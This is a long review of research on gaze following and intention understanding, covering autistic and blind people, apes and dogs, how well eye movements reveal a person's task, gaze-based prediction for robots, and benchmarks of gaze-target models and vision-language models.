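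Freeth, Morgan and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are autistic adults and those high in autistic traits*, had an experimenter sit across a table from 14 autistic and 14 non-autistic adults, with a six-by-six grid of coloured shapes between them. She looked at one shape for either one second or five, and participants then pointed to the shape they thought she had looked at. The autistic adults' average error was 1.38 squares and the non-autistic adults' was 1.08. The squares were three to four centimetres across, so the two groups differed by about a centimetre. Everyone did better than chance, which would have produced an average error of about 2.75 squares, and participants were as accurate when she looked for one second as when she looked for five.

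### Naming the object somebody is looking at

The second half of the common account, that autistic people don't understand what a look means, rests partly on a study of 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic adolescents. *Does decreased visual attention to faces underlie difficulties interpreting eye gaze cues* (Griffin and Scherf, 2020) describes the 26 videos they watched. In each, a woman sat behind a table with six to eight small objects around her, looked at the camera, looked at one object for four seconds and looked back. Participants then chose the name of the object she had looked at from four options: the correct object, a neighbouring one and two further away.

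The autistic adolescents chose correctly 82% of the time and the others 89%. The size of this difference, d, is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (89 − 82) / √((14² + 7²) / 2) ≈ 0.63

This is a moderate difference, and the two groups overlap a lot. If scores followed a bell curve, an autistic participant picked at random would outscore a non-autistic one about a third of the time.

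Griffin and Scherf had expected the autistic adolescents to do worse because they looked less at faces. Eye tracking showed that they did spend less time looking at the woman's face, 3.9 seconds per video against 4.7, but they also looked less at the videos as a whole. Once the researchers allowed for this, the groups didn't differ significantly in how long they looked at her face or at the correct object. Time spent looking at her face didn't predict correct answers in either group.

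They conclude from this that autistic adolescents can follow gaze but have difficulty connecting it with mental states. That is an interpretation, because participants only had to identify which object the woman was looking at. They could do this by working out the angle of her eyes and knowing the word "crayon", without considering why she looked or what she wanted. Someone who judged angles slightly less precisely, like the autistic adults at the grid, would sometimes choose the neighbouring object. Someone who had difficulty with mental states would have no particular reason to choose the neighbouring object over those further away, so the pattern of wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations.

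Everyday conversation may also make gaze harder to use than it is in a quiet laboratory. In *Normal Gaze Cueing in Children with Autism Is Disrupted by Simultaneous Speech*, Potter and Webster (2011) sat eight autistic and nine typical children opposite an experimenter with a small light on either side of his face, and asked them to press a button when one of the lights came on. Both groups responded faster if he had just looked towards that light, even though he had told them that his eyes would give them no information. When he spoke a word as he looked, his gaze still helped the typical children but no longer helped the autistic ones. The study is small and needs repeating, but it suggests that the autistic children had difficulty attending to speech and eyes together, rather than difficulty understanding minds.

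Potter and Webster also describe an experiment by Ristic and colleagues, in which autistic children followed a cartoon face's gaze when it was right 80% of the time but not when it was right only half the time. Typical children followed it in both cases. A later study of 27 autistic and 25 typical children found no significant difference of this kind. Following gaze automatically is no sign of understanding it. If Ristic and colleagues were right, the autistic children used the cue more sensibly than the typical children, who couldn't help following it even when it was useless.

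### What somebody is doing, and why

If autistic people followed gaze well but couldn't understand intentions, they should do badly on tests of intention that don't involve gaze. In *Intention Understanding in Autism* (2009), Boria, Fabbri-Destro and colleagues showed 16 autistic and 25 typical children photographs of a hand touching or grasping an object. The experimenter asked what the person in the photograph was doing and, if the hand was grasping the object, why.

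In the first experiment, the grip was the only clue to the purpose. People pick up scissors one way to cut with them and another way to move them. In the second, the grip always suited using the object, but nearby things in the picture, such as a sheet of paper or a container for the scissors, showed the purpose.

| Question | Errors, autistic children | Errors, typical children |
|---|---|---|
| What is she doing? | 6.5% | 4.2% |
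| Why? (grip for using) | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Why? (grip for moving) | 25.0% | 9.7% |
| Why? (nearby objects suggest using) | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Why? (nearby objects suggest moving) | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The autistic children did clearly worse than the typical children only when they had to tell from a woman's grip alone that she meant to move the object. Even then, half of them made no more mistakes than the worst-performing typical child.

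The published error rates for the first experiment's "why" questions are probably too low. There were 17 questions of each kind, so a child who got one wrong should have an error rate of 5.9%, yet several children have a rate of 2.9%, which is one in 34. Boria and colleagues seem to have divided by the total number of "why" questions. If so, the true rates for the moving grip are about 50% and 19%. The difference between the groups is equally clear either way, but the task would have been much harder for both groups than the published rates indicate.

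When a child sees a hand on a pair of scissors against a blank background and says "to cut", the child is making a reasonable guess from what scissors are for. Boria and colleagues conclude that autistic children understand intentions well from an object's function and surroundings, and have difficulty only when they must rely on the movement of the hand. The last row of the table is good evidence for this. In those pictures, the grip suggested using the scissors and the container suggested putting them away, and the autistic children almost always went by the container. An observer in the kitchen would need the same skill to tell making tea from clearing up, and these children used it without seeing anyone's eyes.

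Other studies contradict the common account more strongly. Carpenter, Pennington and Rogers found in 2001 that autistic preschoolers were not deficient "on any measure involving the understanding of others' intentions". *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) quotes this result in a list of 19 studies in which autistic children or adults understood other people's intentions, goals or desires. In one, autistic preschoolers recognised what a person was trying to do and helped. In another, autistic adults were as good as non-autistic adults at inferring the thoughts and feelings of someone they had just talked to.

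*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* (2015) describes a common test of intention understanding for children too young to explain themselves. An adult tries three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, misses each time and hands the beads and cup to the child. A child who only copies movements will miss too, while one who has understood the attempt will put the beads in. The test isn't perfect, because beads and a cup suggest the same action to a child who never saw the adult try.

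Gernsbacher and Yergeau compiled their list to support an argument. It omits Boria and colleagues' mixed result and can't show how often researchers have found differences. But 19 studies are enough to refute a claim that autistic people in general can't understand intentions.

Some results suggest that autistic children differ from other children in something other than understanding intentions. *Disturbances of Shared Intentionality in Schizophrenia and Autism* (2021) discusses an experiment by Hobson and Lee in which an adult did simple tasks in a distinctive style. Autistic children copied how he reached each goal but not his style, while other children tended to copy both. This fits Tomasello's distinction between understanding what people are doing and wanting to share it with them, though a child might also leave out the style because it doesn't help with the task.

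### Doubts about the tests, and about who misunderstands whom

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also argue that the best-known evidence for a lack of theory of mind in autism hasn't held up in replications. In a 1986 experiment by Baron-Cohen and his colleagues, children arranged pictures to make a story. Autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than typical children on stories that depended on what a character knew. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the pooled difference was 0.04. On another well-known test, in which people explain why a character said something untrue, the difference fell from 1.70 in the original studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications.

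These figures rule out differences as large as the original ones, but not smaller differences. The confidence interval for the picture stories runs from 0.69 in favour of typical children to 0.61 in favour of autistic children, so it allows a difference as large as the one Griffin and Scherf found. For false-belief tasks, Gernsbacher and Yergeau list studies that found no difference instead of pooling all the results, so this part of their argument is weaker.

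Language is a good explanation for many of the failures on these tests. Children have to follow a spoken story and a fairly complicated question, and their vocabulary predicts their scores better than autism does. Children with language impairments also fail more often. So do deaf children, although they can see where people look.

The tests may not even measure a single ability. Across 27 samples, scores on the test with untrue statements had an average correlation of only 0.09 with scores on a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. If there is no general capacity that all these tests measure, researchers have to ask separately whether shared attention builds an understanding of goals, of intentions and of beliefs.

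This makes it hard to use autism to test Baron-Cohen's model. An autistic adult who understands beliefs well would be a counterexample only if she had never developed shared attention, and most of the autistic people in these studies could follow gaze. Good gaze following and poor understanding of intentions in the same people would count against the strong claim, but none of the studies above shows this combination.

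Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, which he calls the double empathy problem, and that researchers usually test only one side. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite evidence that non-autistic people are often just as bad at understanding autistic people. Because everyday interaction depends on both people, this might help explain why, as *Judging meaning* (2020) describes, autistic adults can do reasonably well on tests of social reasoning and still have substantial difficulties in everyday interaction.

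On the inference view, this is expected, because an observer's model of how people behave will work best for people like those it was learned from. In Griffin and Scherf's study, time spent looking at the woman's face varied more among autistic adolescents (a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds) than among the others (1.1 seconds). If a machine learned what looks mean mostly from non-autistic people, that training would probably cause it to misread many autistic users.

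### Apes, monkeys and dogs

Gaze following is so widespread among animals that by itself it is weak evidence of understanding. According to the review *Gaze following: A socio-cognitive skill rooted in deep time*, leopard geckos, red-footed tortoises and archerfish turn to look where another of their kind is looking. The review attributes such turns to a fast reflex that depends on an old part of the brain. A tortoise could follow another tortoise's gaze without knowing what the other wants, though it may understand more than anyone has tested.

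Many animals that follow gaze can't use it to find food. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and then looks at the one with the food. Most species tested do badly. Marmosets in one study followed the experimenter's gaze to the correct container and still failed to find the food. They may not have understood that the look was meant to help them, or may have taken it as a sign that the container belonged to someone else.

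Apes are better at using a person's gesture to find food when the person is competing with them than when the person is trying to help. *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) describes two tests by Hare and Tomasello. In one, a person pointed to the bucket with food in it, and apes looked at the bucket but didn't work out that it held the food. In the other, a person who had been competing with the ape for food stretched an arm towards the bucket through a hole too small to let them reach it. The arm looked much the same in both tests, but this time the apes chose the right bucket.

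Tomasello and Carpenter argue that apes understand a competitor who wants what is in the bucket, but not a person who points to it because she wants them to know what is in it. Human infants understand this kind of pointing at 14 months if they are already playing a finding game with the person. Three young chimpanzees raised by people followed gaze and read intentions much as infants do, but showed almost no sign of sharing attention. They sometimes looked at a person to check what she was doing, but not to share their interest in something with her.

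Competition for food also shows how much apes and monkeys understand about what others can see. When a low-ranking chimpanzee can see two pieces of food and a dominant rival can see only one, it tends to go for the piece its rival can't see. It does this even when it gets a head start and so can't react to what the rival does. Marmosets do this too. Capuchin monkeys lose the preference when they get a head start, which suggests they were reacting to the rival's movements.

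Apes follow gaze and have some understanding of goals, so they don't show that gaze following can occur without goal understanding. They mostly lack joint attention, though, which makes them good evidence that an observer can understand simple goals without it. This fits Tomasello's account, but it is a problem for the view that observers first learn that people have goals by sharing attention.

The apes' failures are less certain than their successes. Chimpanzees are better at finding the food if they leave the room between trials, or if the food is in a tube that the experimenter can see into. They also follow the gaze of other chimpanzees more than that of humans, so an ape that fails to understand a helpful but unfamiliar human may still understand its mother.

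Dogs are better than chimpanzees at using human pointing and gaze to find food, probably because of domestication and a life spent with people. But chimpanzees are better at inferring the food's location from the rattle of a shaken container or the slope of a board with something under it. A machine trained on a lot of human behaviour might similarly become very responsive to people's signals without getting good at inferring anything else about the scene.

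### Sharing attention without sight

Children blind from birth have never followed anyone's gaze, yet they can share attention. *Coordinating attention requires coordinated senses* (2020) gives the example of a child rolling Play-Doh who guides an adult's hand to what she is doing. The adult can join in by resting a hand lightly on the child's hands and the Play-Doh. Through touch, each then knows what the other is attending to, which is all joint attention requires.

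Blind infants also use sound. *A Systematic Review of the Literature on Parenting of Young Children* describes them vocalising more while they explore toys, perhaps to share the experience. From about nine months, some turn their heads and upper bodies towards a noise and vocalise with a questioning intonation, much as a sighted baby might look from a strange object to her mother.

But blind children do seem to share attention less often than sighted children. *Joint Attention and Play Development in Toddlers with Severe Visual Impairment* (Cotuk Yucel and Ozdemir, 2026) compared 17 toddlers who had no perception of light with 20 sighted toddlers of the same language level. An adult tried three times to draw each child's attention to an object. For the blind toddlers, the objects had distinctive sounds and textures, and turning towards a sound or touch counted as a response. On average, the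 blind toddlers responded to 0.47 of the three attempts and the sighted toddlers to 2.95. The blind toddlers also tried less often to direct the adult's attention.

Researchers disagree about whether blind children are late to share attention or share it in ways that sighted observers miss. Some blind children respond by keeping still, presumably to listen, which an observer waiting for them to turn could easily record as no response. Cotuk Yucel and Ozdemir adapted their scoring to touch and sound, but not to stillness. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* (2020) accepts that joint attention in blind children can come later and can take a different form.

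Nameera Akhtar and Morton Ann Gernsbacher argued in 2008 that psychologists give gaze too large a role in explaining how infants come to understand people. Deaf children with hearing parents, for example, seem late to develop joint attention if researchers look only for its visual forms. Researchers could misjudge autistic children in the same way, since these children may be attending to a person without looking at them.

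Blind adults understand what other people are trying to do, so gaze following isn't necessary for understanding intentions, though it may still help. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that blind children are more likely than sighted children to fail false-belief tasks, as the developmental version of the access view would predict. But blind children also can't see what people's hands are doing, their expressions, or the objects around them, and some of the tasks depend on ideas about what somebody has seen. Deaf children, who have full access to gaze, also fail more often, so a lack of access to gaze can't be the whole explanation for late success on these tasks. A lack of information about people in general may explain more of it.

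### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Gaze following isn't sufficient for understanding intentions. The marmosets at the food containers and Nagai's robot followed a look to the right place but couldn't use it. Tortoises and archerfish follow gaze too, which makes it hard to believe that every animal that does so infers mental states. Gaze following isn't necessary either, because blind people learn to understand intentions without it. This is a double dissociation, though an untidy one, because the two sides involve different species and different tests. The autism studies don't support either side, since most of the autistic people in them could follow gaze and many also understood intentions.

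Blind people can understand others without seeing their gaze, which rules out any version of the access view that makes gaze the only route to understanding people. A weaker version could still be true, in which gaze is one of several useful sources of information in development. The blind child with the Play-Doh suggests that gaze matters less than two people doing something together, when each can tell what the other is attending to and wants them to know.

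The evidence from blind children applies only partly to machines. It shows that gaze isn't essential for understanding intentions, so a machine might learn about them from speech, touch or written descriptions of what people do. But blind children also want to share things with other people, talk with them every day and have goals of their own. A machine has none of these unless somebody builds or trains them in, so the children's success doesn't guarantee that a machine would succeed.

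Machines have one advantage over children as experimental subjects. An engineer can switch off a machine's gaze input and test what it still understands, which nobody can do with a sighted child. If the machine is just as good at inferring that a woman is making tea when it doesn't know where she is looking, its inference came from the kettle, the mugs and the rest of the kitchen. Such a machine would also be a more useful assistant to a blind owner, whose eyes may give it no information about what she wants.

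## How much a person's gaze reveals about what they are doing

Switching off a machine's gaze input shows how much the input helped that machine, but a better machine might extract more from it, up to the limit of the information in the eye movements. To find that limit, psychologists give people a task, record their eye movements, and try to work out the task from the recording alone.

### One painting, seven questions

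The best-known evidence comes from the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. Yarbus recorded one viewer looking at Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which a man returns to his family from exile. The viewer looked at the painting seven times for three minutes each, first freely and then with six different instructions. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* describes two of the results. The viewer looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when judging the family's wealth, and at people's faces when judging their ages.

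Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people, who could look for as long as they liked. When asked to estimate how long the man had been away, they spent more than half their time looking at him. When asked to give people's ages, they hardly looked at the furniture. When asked nothing, they spent about a third of their time on the background, which covers more than half of the painting.

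A person's task clearly affects where they look, but a machine has to infer the task from their gaze, which is harder. People who are estimating ages look at faces, but so do people who are trying to remember a name.

### Working backwards from the eyes

In 2012 Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested whether a program could identify people's tasks from their eye movements. Participants looked at photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks. Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) list the tasks as memorising the picture, judging which decade it came from, judging how well the people in it knew each other, and judging how wealthy they were. The program mostly used summary measures, such as the number of fixations (pauses between eye movements), their average length and how much of the picture they covered.

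Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021) report in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* that a program trying to identify viewers' tasks from their eye movements was right 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human judges who saw the paths of the viewers' eyes couldn't identify the tasks either. The eye movements apparently didn't reveal the task, although the program could often use them to identify which photograph someone had been looking at, and even who the viewer was.

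Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same recordings with a different kind of program and gave it more information about where people had looked, including their first five fixations. It identified the task 34.12% of the time. They then recorded 21 people looking at 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions, and their program was right 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% for guessing. Neither result is likely to be luck, so eye movements do contain some information about the task. But a household robot with 24.21% accuracy would misjudge its owner's purpose about three times out of four and do more harm than good.

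One reason for the different results is the choice of measures. *The Changing Landscape* describes an experiment in which people's tasks affected where they looked but not how long each fixation lasted, so a program could have learned little about the task from average fixation length. Summary measures also leave out the order in which people looked at things. Cole and colleagues gave a neural network the raw position of the eye over six seconds, and it correctly identified whether people were searching, memorising or rating a picture 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they gave a network drawings of the eye's path instead, it was right 45% of the time. This suggests that timing and order help, though overlapping lines in the drawings also hid part of the path.

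Accuracy also depends on how different the tasks are. *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013) showed that a program can classify what people are doing from their eye movements. Cole and colleagues object that such studies include reading, and that lines of text make the eyes move in a distinctive way whatever the reader is thinking. They also cite a study by Coco and Keller that did not rely on text and reached 84% accuracy on three tasks: searching a picture, naming it and naming the objects in it. But when Cole and colleagues tried that method on their own recordings, it did no better than guessing.

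Fačevicová and colleagues' program identified which of the seven instructions a viewer had received 54.4% of the time, or 51.7% when it used only the proportion of time spent on each part of the painting. The second version often mistook people who were memorising clothes for people who were judging ages, since both have to look at the people in the painting. It also confused judging the family's wealth with looking freely and with memorising where things were. Gaze showed which part of the painting people needed, but instructions that required looking at the same part were hard to tell apart. It is similarly hard to tell a woman who looks at her kettle to make tea from one who looks at it to check the switch.

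Even 54.4% is probably higher than a machine could achieve elsewhere. Everyone looked at the same painting, so the program could learn that a long look at the man meant the viewer had been asked the last question, which wouldn't help with another picture. Everyone also received the instructions in the same order, so the program may have partly learned to tell a first viewing of the painting from a seventh.

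### Counting the information

These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different numbers of tasks. A common unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally common tasks takes log₂N bits. If a program is right with probability p, the eye movements must contain at least this many bits about the task:

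I = log₂N + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (N − 1))

For Fačevicová and colleagues' seven instructions, N is 7 and p is 0.544, so I = 2.81 − 0.48 − 1.70 = 0.63. The table applies the formula to the published accuracies.

| What the program had to identify | Correct | Guessing | Bits needed | Bits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene's four tasks, first analysis | 25.9% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Greene's four tasks, reanalysis | 34.1% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.03 |
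| Yarbus's seven instructions, 15 scenes | 24.2% | 14.3% | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| Searching, memorising or rating | 53.7% | 33.3% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Yarbus's seven instructions, one painting | 54.4% | 14.3% | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| Searching, naming the picture or naming objects | 84% | 33.3% | 1.6 | 0.79 |

In every case the program found less than one bit of information, the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can give. The formula gives only a minimum, so a better program could find more. On Greene's four tasks, a model by Haji-Abolhassani and Clark that used the order of people's looks reached 59.6% accuracy, or at least 0.39 bits. Cole and colleagues list this as a reanalysis of the same recordings, but Fačevicová and colleagues say it was a new experiment. If so, the improvement may not be entirely due to the model.

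A person's gaze may sometimes reveal nothing about their purpose. Taya, Windridge and Osman (2012), in *Looking to Score*, showed people clips of a tennis match and told some just to watch and others to judge which player won the point. The instructions affected where viewers believed they had looked, but not how their eyes moved. Presumably the match largely determined where everyone looked.

### When the hands are busy

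Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011) argue in *Eye guidance in natural vision* that in everyday activities people choose where to look on principles one wouldn't expect from picture-viewing studies. People looking at a painting can't do anything with the objects in it, but someone pouring boiling water has to look at the right thing at the right moment.

In a 2001 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, nine people picked up a small bar, touched a switch with its tip and put it back. They looked at where they would grip the bar, then at the switch, then at the surface where the bar would go. They never looked at their hand or the moving bar. Their eyes left each place at about the moment the hand or bar finished its task there. In 1999, Land and colleagues recorded people making tea. Each step, such as lifting the kettle, took about four to six fixations on the objects involved, and the eyes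 usually led the hands by a second or less. *On the nature of eye-hand coordination in natural steering behavior* describes a lead of up to a second as a common finding when people handle objects.

If the woman in the kitchen looks at the kettle while her hand is moving towards it, she is very probably about to grasp it. This is good evidence of her goal, but it comes late. A robot would have one second to respond, which is enough time to move its arm out of her way but not to fetch the milk.

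The eyes don't always lead the hand, either. In Flanagan Lab's *Eye-hand coordination during motor learning*, people learning a new way to control a cursor followed it with their eyes at first, and looked ahead to the target only after considerable practice. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, people watched their hands more closely after their fingers were numbed. In *Very Slow Search and Reach*, people searching for a target seldom moved their hand straight towards the object they were examining. A robot that predicts actions from gaze will therefore do best with a skilled person following a routine. It will do worse with beginners, people who have lost feeling in their fingers and people who can't find what they are looking for, though these people may need its help most.

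The same problem affects people who teach robots. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to move cutlery into a cup or onto a knife rest, using their bare hands and three robot-like devices. The most demanding device required them to move one robot arm while a second arm, further away, copied it. With this device, they looked less at the cutlery and its destination and more at the gripper, probably because they couldn't feel what it was doing. Reminding people to look at the objects helped.

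Ishida and colleagues then used gaze recorded with each device to train a robot to put a fork in a cup. With distracting objects on the table, the robot picked up the fork in 3 of 16 attempts when trained without gaze, 11 when trained with gaze from bare-handed people, and none when trained with gaze from people using the paired arms. Those people had looked at the gripper to see where it was, information the robot already had from its joints. *GazeAct* also used gaze from people steering a robot remotely, so its recordings may include a lot of gaze directed at the gripper for the same reason.

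### Guessing the next ingredient

Gaze can also reveal a choice before the person announces it. *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (2015) recorded 13 pairs of people making sandwiches. One person acted as the customer and asked for 15 of the 23 ingredients on the table, one at a time, while the other added them to the sandwich. Customers could not point at or touch the ingredients. The pair then swapped roles.

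Predicting that the customer would ask for the ingredient she had looked at last was right for 65% of 276 requests. Guessing would have been right 4% to 11% of the time, depending on how many ingredients were left. A program trained to also use how often and for how long the customer had looked at each ingredient was right 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke. Total looking time was its most useful measure.

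If the remaining ingredients were equally popular, the customers' gaze contained at least 1.7 to 2.7 bits of information about the next request, far more than viewers' gaze contained about their tasks in the painting experiments. But the program had an easier problem. The researchers call the chosen ingredient the customer's intention, though it is closer to a goal, and the program didn't have to infer why the customer wanted it. It needed only a record of how people look at things they are about to request, not a model of the customer.

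The program also only had to make predictions when a request was coming, whereas most looks in a kitchen don't lead to one. Suppose a robot uses a similar program on 100 occasions, and the woman wants it to fetch something on 20 of them. It brings the right thing about 15 times and the wrong thing about 5 times. If it also mistakes a quarter of the other 80 occasions for requests, it brings 20 more things she didn't want, and only about 15 of its 40 deliveries would be right.

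When gaze is ambiguous, the kind of knowledge used in inverse planning could help. For example, if a customer has looked equally at the jelly and the bologna but has just asked for peanut butter, jelly is the better guess.

### Interested, or trying to show something

An assistant also needs to know whether a look is meant for it. Jording, Engemann and colleagues (2019), in *Distinguishing Social From Private Intentions Through the Passive Observation of Gaze Cues*, tested whether people can tell this from the eyes alone. In the laboratory, 34 people watched an animated face that looked at them, or somewhat below their eyes, and then glanced to one side. Participants judged whether the person either "wanted to show me something" or "was interested in something".

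People were more likely to say that the face wanted to show them something if it had first made eye contact and if its eyes then moved further to the side. The size of the glance also affected whether they thought the face was privately interested in something, but eye contact made little difference to that judgement. Jording and colleagues conclude that eye contact does not reliably predict a wish to communicate and can occur without one.

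The two purposes can go together, since people often show others what interests them. The experiment can't show how often such judgements are right, but it suggests that even people need more than someone's gaze to tell whether that person is pointing out the kettle or checking if it is on. They also need something like a word, a gesture or some knowledge of the situation.

### Looks that mislead

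Eye trackers miss covert attention, as when a woman listens for the kettle while reading her phone, but facial expressions may reveal it. In *Social perception of other people's covert attention in a real-world setting*, people sat face to face and one tried to work out where the other was secretly attending. Both people and machines did this better than chance from subtle facial expressions, whether the hidden attention was to a sight or a sound. They may still have been wrong often, and smart glasses that film only the eyes would miss most of the face.

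People also look at things they don't intend to use. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* presents evidence that people viewing a picture with no particular task tend to look at the objects that explain what is happening in it. A guest might look at a steaming kettle just to work out why the window has misted up. Her gaze would be a good guide to what matters in the kitchen, but a robot would be wrong to treat it as a sign of what she was about to do.

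Checking is harder to recognise because it is part of the task. Ishida and colleagues cite research identifying four purposes that many looks serve in everyday activities: finding the next object, directing the hand, lining up one object with another, and checking an object's state. A look at the kettle could serve any of these purposes. Hand movements may help to distinguish them, since a look that directs the hand usually comes just before a reach, while someone checking that the kettle is off may never reach for it. But a robot may switch the kettle on before it can tell that no reach is coming.

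People can also use their eyes to deceive. A footballer may look left and pass right, and a child may avoid looking at the cupboard where he has hidden the biscuits. An observer who suspects a bluff can give the look less weight, but a program trained only on examples without deception will make the wrong prediction with high confidence.

Even people who aren't trying to deceive anyone may change where they look when somebody is watching. Jording and colleagues cite evidence that people then control their gaze to keep it socially acceptable. Someone wearing glasses that track her gaze for an assistant may similarly avoid looking at a letter she wants to keep private, or stare at the kettle until the assistant responds. Staring is then a kind of pointing, which makes it clearer which object she means but not what she wants done with it.

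### From direction to preference

Gaze supports the first two of the five steps from direction to preference well if the person wears an eye tracker. The trackers in the sandwich study were accurate to about half a degree, or roughly six millimetres at 70 centimetres, which is easily enough to tell a kettle from a toaster. The second step is less certain for an observer without a tracker. Yu and Smith (2013) point out in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* that gaze direction doesn't identify its target precisely, especially among many objects.

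Gaze is good evidence of a person's goal when they are already reaching for something or about to choose from a short list. An observer can infer intentions from gaze only if different purposes would make people look at different things and the observer knows what those purposes are.

Gaze reveals least about a person's preferences. The sandwich customers had to ask for 15 of the 23 ingredients, so some of them probably asked for things they didn't much like. The program could predict that a customer was about to ask for pickles, but not whether she would have wanted them in her own sandwich.

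## Can current AI models tell where people look and point?

The customers in the sandwich study wore eye trackers, but a household robot usually has to work out what people are looking at from its own camera's images of them and their surroundings. Engineers have built specialised models for this, and researchers have also tested whether general vision-language models can do it without special training.

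### From a picture to a gaze target

In 2015 Recasens and colleagues built a model with two branches, and many later designs have followed it. These models work roughly like this:

1. The model receives a picture and a box marking one person's head.
2. The head branch examines a crop of the head to estimate which way the person is looking.
3. The scene branch examines the whole picture and picks out things the person might be looking at.
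4. The model combines the two into a heatmap, a grid laid over the picture that gives each cell a probability of containing the gaze target. The most probable cell is its answer.

To train such a model, researchers need pictures in which somebody has marked the gaze target. Recasens and colleagues collected these too, in a dataset called GazeFollow. Training adjusts the model until its heatmap resembles a blurred spot centred on the mark.

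Ryan, Bati and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in *Gaze-LLE*. They took image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model they left unchanged, and trained only a small decoder to turn the features into a heatmap. They tagged the image patches containing the person's head instead of using a separate head crop. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) brought the head crop back in *PAGE* and let the two branches exchange information at several stages. The table gives the average distance between each answer and the marked gaze target, as a fraction of the picture's size.

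| | GazeFollow (photographs) | VideoAttentionTarget (video) | ChildPlay (video of children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasens and colleagues, 2015 | 0.190 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaze-LLE, 2024 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| PaGE, July 2026 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| One person | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

In a square photograph showing three metres of kitchen, an error of 0.080 would be 24 centimetres, which could be enough to mistake the toaster for the kettle. PaGE still seems to be the best model. In a comparison from November 2026, *Gaze World Model* (2026), which also forecasts where a person will look over the next second, found that PaGE performed much better than Gaze-LLE.

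PaGE's better-than-human score on GazeFollow means that it agrees with the consensus of human observers better than a typical individual does. About ten people marked each test photograph, and the human score reflects how far one person's mark tends to be from the others'. The consensus may be wrong, because these people were guessing too, and Ye and colleagues found cases where they had marked the gaze of the wrong person. In another dataset, GOO-Real, researchers told people in a shop setting which product to look at, so the researchers knew the right answer. PaGE's error there was 0.140, but many of the people had their backs to the camera, and nobody measured how well human observers do on these pictures.

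### When the head points one way and the eyes another

People usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so a model can do well on ordinary photographs without using the eyes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs to separate head direction from gaze direction. Each shows a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two to four objects. In some he turned his head freely, in others he pointed it at the object he was looking at, and in the rest he kept it pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to another.

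The models had to choose the object from a list. The table shows how often they were right when the man turned his head naturally. The scores for people come from 59 participants who saw an earlier set of photographs of about the same difficulty.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
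| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In a preliminary round with 111 vision-language models, 94 did no better than chance by a statistical test. Sharper pictures didn't help GPT-5.2.

The photographs in which only the eyes moved suggest why. A model that gives the same answer for all of them is not using the eyes, and every vision-language model in the main study did this more often than expected by chance. When there were at least three objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the one the man's head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. GPT-4o's answers did depend somewhat on his eyes. The infants in Corkum and Moore's experiment also followed the head when it conflicted with the eyes. A robot that followed the head would infer that a woman facing the stove was looking at her saucepan, even if she had just glanced sideways at the kettle.

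The human participants saw only photographs with natural head movements, so the study doesn't show how well people do when the head and eyes point in different directions. The researchers told the models to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered the models' scores.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training data, because few of its pictures clearly show eyes looking in a different direction from the head. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE on 70% of their photographs, including the earlier set. Its accuracy on new photographs in which the head and eyes disagreed rose from 16% to 34%. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the model got about 98% of its training photographs right and so had probably memorised many of them.

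PaGE's results suggest that a model's design matters too. Without training on these photographs, its largest version was right 72% of the time and a smaller one 76%, compared with 45% for Gaze-LLE. The largest version learned from the same kinds of marked pictures as Gaze-LLE, so the improvement probably came from its newer image model and the head crop, which gives it a closer view of the eyes. But these scores combine all the photographs, and PaGE may still go wrong when the head and eyes point in different directions.

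### Asking general models about gaze

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) turned GazeFollow into 489,000 questions and answers for vision-language models. The questions cover four tasks: describing the object a person is looking at, choosing the direction of their gaze from eight options, giving the coordinates of the gaze target, and recognising when a question doesn't identify one person. An example of the last is "What is the man in a black suit looking at?" when there are two such men. The table shows results from December 2025 on a sample of 1,000. The first and last columns are scores out of 1.

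| | Describing the object | Choosing the direction | Recognising unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 44% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 58% | 0.70 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.60 | 49% | 0.69 |
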